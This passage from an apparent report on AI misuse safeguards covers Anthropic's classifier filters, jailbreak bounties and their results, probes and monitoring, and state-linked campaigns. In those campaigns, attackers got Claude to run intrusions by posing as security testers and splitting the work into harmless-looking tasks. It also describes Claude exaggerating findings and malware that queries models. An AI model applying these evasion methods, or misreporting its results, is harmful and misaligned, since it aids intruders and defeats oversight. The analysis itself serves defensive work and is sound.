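Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates after four successive tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. The system stops at the third token, so it doesn't matter that the fourth looks safer. For this reason, the researchers wanted the filter to learn from its highest estimate so far. Training on the highest estimate alone can be unstable, because only one token then affects each correction. They therefore used a mixture:

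training estimate = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, the result at the fourth token is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5.

### The bounty and the automated test

Anthropic tested a prototype in the bounty programme described earlier. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (likely range 3,242 to 7,417) on ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. For each question, the researchers made a checklist of important points from an unprotected model's answers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half of an unprotected model's average score.

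No report succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others obtained answers so long that they scored points by length. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug in the software around the output filter, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer.

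The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial service. Anthropic then trained smaller filters with a longer list of permitted content, this time for chemical weapons only, and tested them on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

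A separate comparison used a sample of requests from the bounty to find out how much each safeguard contributed.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

Refusal training made little difference here, probably because so many participants had reworded their questions to look harmless. The input filter accounted for most of the improvement.

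### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a protected version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline, because the participant who used it had to supply parts of an answer. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

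The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. On a live service, it could have retrained them on successful attacks, as in the Rapid Response experiments, and investigated accounts that kept setting them off.

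Willison (2025) was disappointed that the bounty looked only for a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The nine reports that succeeded on more than six questions support his point. The argument for Anthropic's measure is that a complicated project needs every step. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't get a missing step from a textbook or another model. The number of questions answered is therefore worth publishing even when no jailbreak is universal.

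### Exchange classifiers and two-stage filtering

In later tests, Anthropic found two general weaknesses in the pair of filters. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), replaces the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It checks the request alone, then rechecks the exchange as the answer grows. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often in this design (see the section on encoding), but it needs 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model now has to read the answers too.

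The next version saved money by using two stages. A small filter checks everything and sends about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one, which makes the final decision. Because the small filter never refuses a request itself, it can be cheap to run and can flag requests on fairly weak evidence.

The final version uses a probe as its first stage. Like OMNIGUARD, it reads the numbers that the main model computes as it processes text, which are called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

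*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. A positive *z* suggests harm and a negative *z* suggests safety. If *a* = (2, −1), *w* = (0.5, 1) and *b* = −1, then *z* = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which corresponds to a 27% probability of harm. A probe needs very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the paper estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

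One odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. Over four tokens, for example, scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1, so the 5 would not trigger an alarm.

The researchers also had to train the probe with labels that apply only to whole conversations. If two conversations begin with the same innocent question about chemistry and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared beginning as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore weighted each position in proportion to *e*^*z*, where *z* is the probe's score at that position, so that training concentrates on the positions with the highest scores. If three positions have scores of −2, 0 and 3, the last gets about 95% of the weight. The probe can then give the innocent beginning a low score. A high score in a harmless conversation also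 gets a large weight, so training strongly corrects such false alarms.

When the probe is suspicious, the system calls a separate filter and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × filter

If the probe scores 2 and the filter scores −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the filter can outweigh the probe. The combination detected attacks better than either part alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

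In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares the four designs, with the cost of the older pair set at 100.

| Design | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
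| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the large reduction in computation. The evidence on refusals is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older design's rate was only 0.073% when Anthropic measured it again, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design. The final version also refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

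The evidence that the final version is harder to defeat is also limited, because its rate is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 queries. At the older pair's rate, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The four versions also protected different Claude models, and the bounty's questions and payments changed over time. Still, every version after the first had a lower rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

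OpenAI also uses two stages. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, its first stage is a fast filter that checks whether content is about a particular subject, such as biology, and its second is a filter that takes more compute and examines only the content on that subject. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. A subject filter has a simpler task, and an innocent-sounding purpose doesn't affect its decision, but it sends all biology content to the second stage, including harmless content such as students' homework. It could also miss a biology question disguised as another subject.

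### Rare abuse and false alarms

The earlier example of a service with one abusive request in a thousand is probably too pessimistic for questions about weapons. Suppose instead that a provider receives 10 million requests a day and that one in 10,000 is malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the 1,000 malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 950 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is correct.

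A second stage can remove most of the false alerts. In the second row of the table, another filter examines these 10,949 requests, catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In the third row, the provider makes the first stage much more sensitive, so it passes on 99% of the malicious requests and 5.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage catches 96% of the malicious requests it receives and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones.

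| Arrangement | Requests reaching the second stage | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | None | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Strict first stage, then second stage | 10,949 | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| Suspicious first stage, then second stage | 550,935 | 950 | 1,100 | 46% |

The second row has the fewest false alerts but misses 47 malicious requests that the single filter caught, because a request has to set off both filters. The third row catches as many as the single filter with about a ninth of the false alerts, but the more compute-intensive filter has to examine 50 times as many requests as in the second row. Spending five minutes on every alert would take about 912 hours a day with the single filter and about 84 with the strict two-stage system.

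Real filters may do worse than this because their mistakes overlap. If the first stage wrongly flags a harmless request, such as a toxicologist's question about an antidote, the second stage is more likely than usual to flag it too. Combining a probe with a separate filter reduces this problem because they make different mistakes.

At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, 10 million requests would lead to 5,000 refusals. If only 1,000 of those requests were malicious, at least 4,000 of the refusals would be mistakes. Nobody outside the company knows what share of refusals are actually mistakes.

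### Times to find a universal jailbreak

Safety researchers increasingly describe a filter by how long experts need to defeat it. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described tests of two models released six months apart. The institute's experts used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model in 10 minutes. The second took them more than seven hours, and they had to develop a new method. The institute expected a novice to take far longer.

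The institute had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The improvement was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours. Models were often easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology.

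More capable models were not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In a public competition to attack AI agents, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. The institute concluded that protection depends mostly on how much work a company puts into protecting its models.

The next table gives the results of the tests Anthropic organised. The effort is the total for all participants, and the last column gives the time the successful person or team needed.

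| Protection | Total effort | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Over 3,000 hours | None | |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | One, plus a borderline case | Sixth or seventh day |
| Separate filters, later test | 695,000 queries | Four | 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | One | 100 hours |
| Two stages | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty | |
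| Two stages with probe | About 1,736 hours | None | |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Over 1,000 hours | None | |

Total numbers of people and hours can make a filter look stronger than it is, because a thousand people who each spend one hour on the same well-known tricks may learn less than one expert does in a week. Participants in the bounty for the two-stage version found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A blank cell in the last column therefore means only that the participants did not find a universal jailbreak.

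According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in a short first round of testing. In the launch announcement, Anthropic accepts that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, and it aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can detect an attacker before the method is widely used. Under this plan, a delay of seven hours of expert work helps only if the company notices the attempts within that time.

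Days after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company did not consider it a real jailbreak. Independent testing is more valuable because outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. But the UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the next model, before its release, though it had tested Mythos 5 (Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

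### Displacement to other models

The best-documented case of a filter leading a user to switch models is Zhipu's move from Claude Fable to models it thought had weaker safeguards. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Zhipu wanted to improve the computer-security skills of its upcoming GLM 5.3 model. Its researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice problems and planned to train GLM 5.3 on leading American models' answers to them. After Fable's filters spoiled their attempts, they took the answers from another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

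The filters protected Fable's abilities, and Zhipu had to work with other models. But it still obtained training data, partly with the help of a Claude model. The benefit of the filters in such a case is the difference between what the attacker wanted and what it could get from another model. If an attacker needs help with ten tasks, and Fable could do all of them but an older model only eight, filters that block all ten on Fable prevent two.

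Two biology cases in the same report show that a filter's effect depends heavily on which model the user turns to instead. A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services spent weeks planning risky work on bird flu. Filters on the stronger models limited this person to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic believes gave mostly clerical help. Limiting the researcher to weaker models probably prevented most of the harm. The other case involved a platform for virologists. Its developers automatically used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. With this routing in place, Claude's refusals hardly hinder the user.

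All three accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its filters as stronger than its competitors'. Its admission that the work continued elsewhere, partly on older Anthropic models, is more convincing because it doesn't flatter the company.

Filters that push attackers to other models can still give defenders time. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers being able to use it easily. Software companies can use this period to repair flaws, and governments can use it to prepare. The buffer ends when a cheap or unprotected model has the same ability. The institute found that open models were only four to eight months behind the leading ones at the time.

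### Narrow and wide filters

A narrow filter blocks a few subjects that could lead to mass deaths, while a wide one also blocks much ordinary work that an attacker might find useful. Anthropic's biology filters were narrow until 2026 and were meant to stop beginners from making known biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company widened them to cover most requests about biology and chemistry. It said it did so because well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous research and because models had become much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, the underlying model did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

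A narrow filter can be strict without disturbing many honest users, since few people need, for example, instructions for a nerve agent. The UK institute suggests that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend for this reason. Testers can also concentrate on a small area. A wide filter affects many more people, such as students, doctors and programmers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that set off Fable's filter as "sometimes comically" broad.

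Advocates of wide filters can point to two further cases from Anthropic's report, in which researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The narrow filter allowed nearly all of this work, as its designers had intended. A wider filter would have blocked it, along with research on painkillers that uses the same methods. Anthropic concluded that a filter alone can't resolve such cases because it can't determine the user's intent, and that companies should offer these abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

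Wide filters also leave more room for error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many computer-security requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter reaches only those requests. Anthropic thinks this happened in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and write code demonstrating one of them. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could write the demonstration.

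The American government took the report much more seriously. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic also retrained the filter, which now blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but more often stops harmless coding.

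Anthropic makes wide filters less disruptive by passing blocked requests on Fable to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% flagged by the narrower filters, because that was a share of traffic, not sessions. If each request had a 0.05% chance of setting off a filter, a session of 100 requests would have a 1 − 0.9995^100, or 4.9%, chance of setting one off at least once. The launch figure also doesn't measure how often the filters make a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the same division between a version for everyone, with extra safeguards, and a less restricted version called Mythos.

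How much a filter should block also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks in computer security. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. That jailbreak would have scored as severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but scores 0 today because every scanner detects it.

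The same reasoning favours wide filters on a new model that is clearly ahead of the rest, and narrower ones once other models catch up. The argument for narrowing is weaker for filters on weapons that could kill thousands of people, where even a short delay may justify many mistaken refusals. Anthropic has said that it hopes to narrow Fable's filters as soon as possible, but it widened them after the Amazon report.

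## Agents that carry out intrusions and malware that calls a model, since 2025

In the cases from 2023 and 2024, a person asked a model for code and then ran it. An agent takes over most of that work. Its user gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser, a command line and a network scanner. The model picks a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. A programmer can use this loop to have an agent edit and rerun a failing program until it works, and an attacker can use it to break into a company.

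Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* how attackers gave models more of their work over about six months in 2025. In March they were still copying text out of a chatbot. After the release of Claude Code, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, one group had built a system in which Claude carried out most of an intrusion.

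### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic calls this group GTG-1002 and attributes it with high confidence to the Chinese state. China's Foreign Ministry replied that China does not support hacking. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

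The operators built a framework around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of the model. Claude mapped a target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested code to exploit them. It then collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept written records, so the operators could resume an intrusion days later or pass it to another team. Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers also use.

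People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. Anthropic timed two parts of the work.

| Part of the intrusion | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Searching and copying a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

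Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion. Their share of the time could be even smaller than 10%. For example, ten minutes of review after four hours of work by Claude is 4% of the total.

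The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing a client's defences, and by giving each instance only one piece of the job. Real testers routinely scan servers and check whether passwords work, and no instance had the information that would have shown what the pieces were for.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it may be temporary because an attacker can automate much of the checking. One Russian-speaking criminal group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report had a workflow that retested every finding before adding it to a report.

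### Detection within two weeks

Logan Graham of Anthropic explained the detection to American lawmakers in December 2025, in testimony published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The company's automated systems include filters for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are patterns analysts write to recognise known malicious material. One of these systems raised an alarm within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and gave technical details to other AI companies with which it had sharing agreements.

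The group hid its location behind a network of relays and spread the work over many accounts, but its combined activity showed patterns that no single request would. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person typing. Anthropic had initially reported thousands of requests per second, and corrected this a day later. The group put in large amounts of data and got comparatively little text back, which suggested that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to somebody. The operators also kept office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a Chinese holiday.

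At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. He suggested that any request to find weaknesses in one's own systems should be flagged immediately. That rule would mostly flag honest customers. Anthropic itself offers customers a command that searches their code for weaknesses.

His concern about the delay is easier to support. At four hours each time, one instance of Claude could find and exploit a weakness 84 times in two weeks. In 2026, intruders linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters used one stolen access token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that takes days to notice such an attack can only stop later ones.

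### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's internet addresses, which other defenders could search for. He added that the techniques were all familiar and that existing products could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. The company has since become more open, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several groups.

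Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in. The timings in the table cover only a small part of this. They are examples from an unspecified number of intrusions, and Anthropic has not published the prompts, the failed attempts or a comparison with ordinary automated tools.

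Klein, of Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part. His description was more modest than Anthropic's announcement, in which the company called the campaign a large-scale attack "without substantial human intervention". He estimated that the same work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the model saved a skilled group a lot of labour than that it carried out the attack without people.

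TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. His objection reflects an experience many security professionals share, that models refuse much of their legitimate work. But a professional who openly asks for a complete exploit may well get more refusals than a dishonest user who asks for one harmless-looking part at a time. Logs that Cisco Talos later recovered also showed models accepting brief claims that the user had permission.

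Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American service that could watch it, and suggested that the group wanted to be noticed. Graham's simpler explanation was that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

### What had spread by September 2026

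Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of attacker it had investigated was now working the way GTG-1002 had. Some had built their own frameworks, and others had downloaded public ones designed for security testing.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the group Midnight Blizzard. It planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if one detected it, changed and rebuilt the malware until that product no longer did. Human operators mostly chose the targets and adjusted the written instructions for these workflows. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

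When a security company learned to recognise a piece of malware, the attackers used to lose days or weeks of work. If agents can rebuild the malware, each new detection takes more work from the defenders than from the attackers. Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory", and it gives no figures for how quickly the group's agents succeeded.

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, at least two of whom were undergraduates. It targeted about 50 organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many others, and files carried target lists and instructions over from one session to the next. Thirteen agents collected public documents, such as military publications, on a fixed schedule. Others searched security products for unknown flaws, and one workflow turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The operators confirmed several flaws in their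 own laboratory. They personally took part only in intrusions against Chinese victims, but their automated workflows also targeted foreign governments.

Anthropic states that none of the operations in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. This is hard to reconcile with GTG-10007's discovery of new flaws unless "technique" means the general kind of attack, since exploiting flaws in network devices is an established practice.

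The report also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious cases, a person directed every step. Autonomy mainly lets one person attack more targets. The French-speaking hacktivist who relied on stolen keys worked alone, targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Anthropic confirmed fewer successful intrusions by GTG-1002, a well-funded state group.

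Google's reports show a similar development, but later. In February 2026, three months after Anthropic's disclosure, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found a tool said to produce autonomous agents, but no evidence that attackers had used such abilities. The delay shows how much each company's picture depends on its own sources. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a suspected Chinese group that used agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm. According to CyberInsider, Google's September findings included a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. In October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on machine-speed intrusions that use ARTEX and similar frameworks. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced a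 shift to autonomous attacks and promoted the company's own defensive product.

### Malware that queries a model

Ordinary malware contains all its instructions when it arrives on a victim's computer, so antivirus companies can study a copy and update their products to recognise it. Some newer malware contains a prompt and an API key in place of part of its code. When it runs, it sends the prompt to a model's API and executes the code or commands it receives. These can differ each time, which makes them harder to recognise.

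The table shows four programs of this kind that Google has examined.

| Program | Model | What it asked for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | New versions of its own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model | Commands to collect documents and system information | Used against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Code to download and start a second program | Probably a proof of concept |
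| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Where to tap on an Android phone's screen | Unclear, as Google names no victims |

PROMPTFLUX, malware found in June 2025, attracted attention because one version was supposed to rewrite itself every hour. Google Threat Intelligence Group found unfinished features and a limit on calls to Gemini. In one version, the developer had switched off the function that replaced the old code with the new. The malware could not break into a computer or network in that state.

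PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. The Russian state group APT28 disguised it as an image generator. While the victim used it, the program requested commands from the model in the background to steal data. It ran them without checking them, so a wrong answer from the model could make the theft fail.

HONESTCUE, from September 2025, ran the code it received in memory without saving it to disk, so a disk scan would miss it. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought that one person or a small group with modest skills was still testing it. PROMPTSPY is closer to an agent because it sends Gemini a goal and a description of the phone's screen, then carries out the taps and swipes that Gemini returns. The security company ESET first identified it, and Google later found that its developers had designed it for more tasks than ESET had reported.

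In November 2025 Google listed five AI-enabled malware programs and wrote that attackers were deploying such malware in active operations. At the time, attackers had used three of the five in operations. One of these, FRUITSHELL, contained text meant to mislead security systems that use AI, and did not need to query a model itself. Google has not confirmed an operational victim for any of the three malware programs that used Gemini.

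### The API as a point of control

An API provider can disable part of a malicious program that depends on its API. Suppose 1,000 infected computers run copies of a program that asks a model for new code every hour, all using the same API key. The provider receives 24,000 requests a day with nearly the same prompt from 1,000 places, which is much easier to notice than a set of reworded jailbreaks. If the provider cancels the key, every copy stops receiving code at once, and nobody has to find the infected computers. An analyst who obtains one copy can also read the key and report it.

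Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY, and used what it learned from PROMPTFLUX to train Gemini and its filters to refuse such requests. PROMPTSPY's designers had prepared for losing access by letting its operators send new API keys to infected phones without reinstalling the program, so cancelling one key would interrupt it only until the operators sent another.

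Other programs avoid the problem by using somebody else's access. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen keys for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. QUIETVAULT, a password stealer that Google has seen in operations, used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. In both cases the provider may see only the victim's normal account. An attacker can also run an open model on a private server, where no provider can cancel access, though defenders could still block the server's address. Cutting off access to the model doesn't remove the malware from the computer or recover files it has already stolen.

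### From single requests to whole sessions

Google pointed out that HONESTCUE's prompt is not malicious in itself. It is a request for a short piece of code that many legitimate programs contain, and it is harmful only because of the program that sends it. The same was true of the tasks in the GTG-1002 campaign, so a better filter for single requests would not solve the problem.

Agents give the provider more evidence than chatbots did. When someone copies code from a chatbot and runs it elsewhere, the provider doesn't see what happens. An agent sends the result of each tool call back to the model to choose the next step, so the provider receives those results. They may include the name of a ministry or the contents of a customer database, which could contradict a user's claim to be running a test.

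A sequence of actions is stronger evidence of misuse than any single action, as with requests for building blocks of malware. Someone who finds a weakness in a system, uses it to get in, tries the passwords found there on other machines and then copies the data may well be an intruder, though an authorised tester might do most of the same things. The number of targets helps to distinguish them, because a tester normally works for one client at a time, whereas GTG-1002 pursued several organisations at once.

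That group divided its targets and tasks among accounts, so a provider had to connect the accounts to see this. Shared infrastructure and working hours can link accounts, and the memory files that agents use might too. GTG-10007 loaded saved instructions into later sessions. If the same long text appeared in apparently unrelated accounts, it would be a strong sign that they had a common owner.

Some of the evidence is outside the model provider's records. In July 2026 Microsoft described one of the methods that GTG-20006 used, two months before Anthropic published its account. Microsoft could study the attack from the victims' side, and Anthropic the preparation. Sharing indicators lets each company search its own records for the part it missed.

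After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber filters and began testing early-warning systems for autonomous attacks. Its reports on the three groups do not include how many such attacks these systems catch or how often they flag honest customers. They give a detection time only for GTG-1002, two weeks, and one case can't show whether detection has become faster. The best available measurements come from laboratory tests of monitors that compare requests across accounts, such as the one by Sabolić and colleagues, but those tests used forbidden questions rather than intrusions that last for days.

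Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period to August 2026. Its strict filters may have stopped such activity or pushed it to other models, or the company may have failed to detect it.

### The privacy cost of longer monitoring

To connect the parts of a slow campaign, a provider has to keep records for at least as long as the campaign lasts. A service that handles 10 million sessions a day, nearly all of them from people who have done nothing wrong, would have to store 140 million sessions to cover two weeks and 900 million to cover 90 days.

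Agent sessions are also more sensitive than most chats. A coding agent may read a company's entire codebase, passwords and customer records, including data about people who have never used the service. Anyone who broke into the provider's archive would find all of this in one place.

Anthropic's reports show how much an investigator can learn from such records. The company worked out when GTG-1002's operators took their lunch breaks, and learned that one member of GTG-10007 had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job at another. These details helped it identify attackers, but the same methods would reveal as much about an innocent customer whose account raised a false alarm.

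A provider could reduce the cost by keeping only flagged sessions for a long time. But the first steps of an intrusion often look harmless, so the provider might delete them before a later step was flagged. It could instead keep short summaries or numerical fingerprints of every session and delete the text. It could still find similar sessions, but investigators could no longer check whether a suspicious summary was accurate, and a wrongly accused customer would have less evidence for an appeal.

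Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may have good reasons not to let a provider store any of their data. The provider can still filter their requests as they arrive, but it can't search for links between them later. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic make data storage a condition of much of their verified access for security work. A professional who wants the model's help with penetration tests therefore has to let the provider keep a record of weaknesses in clients' systems.
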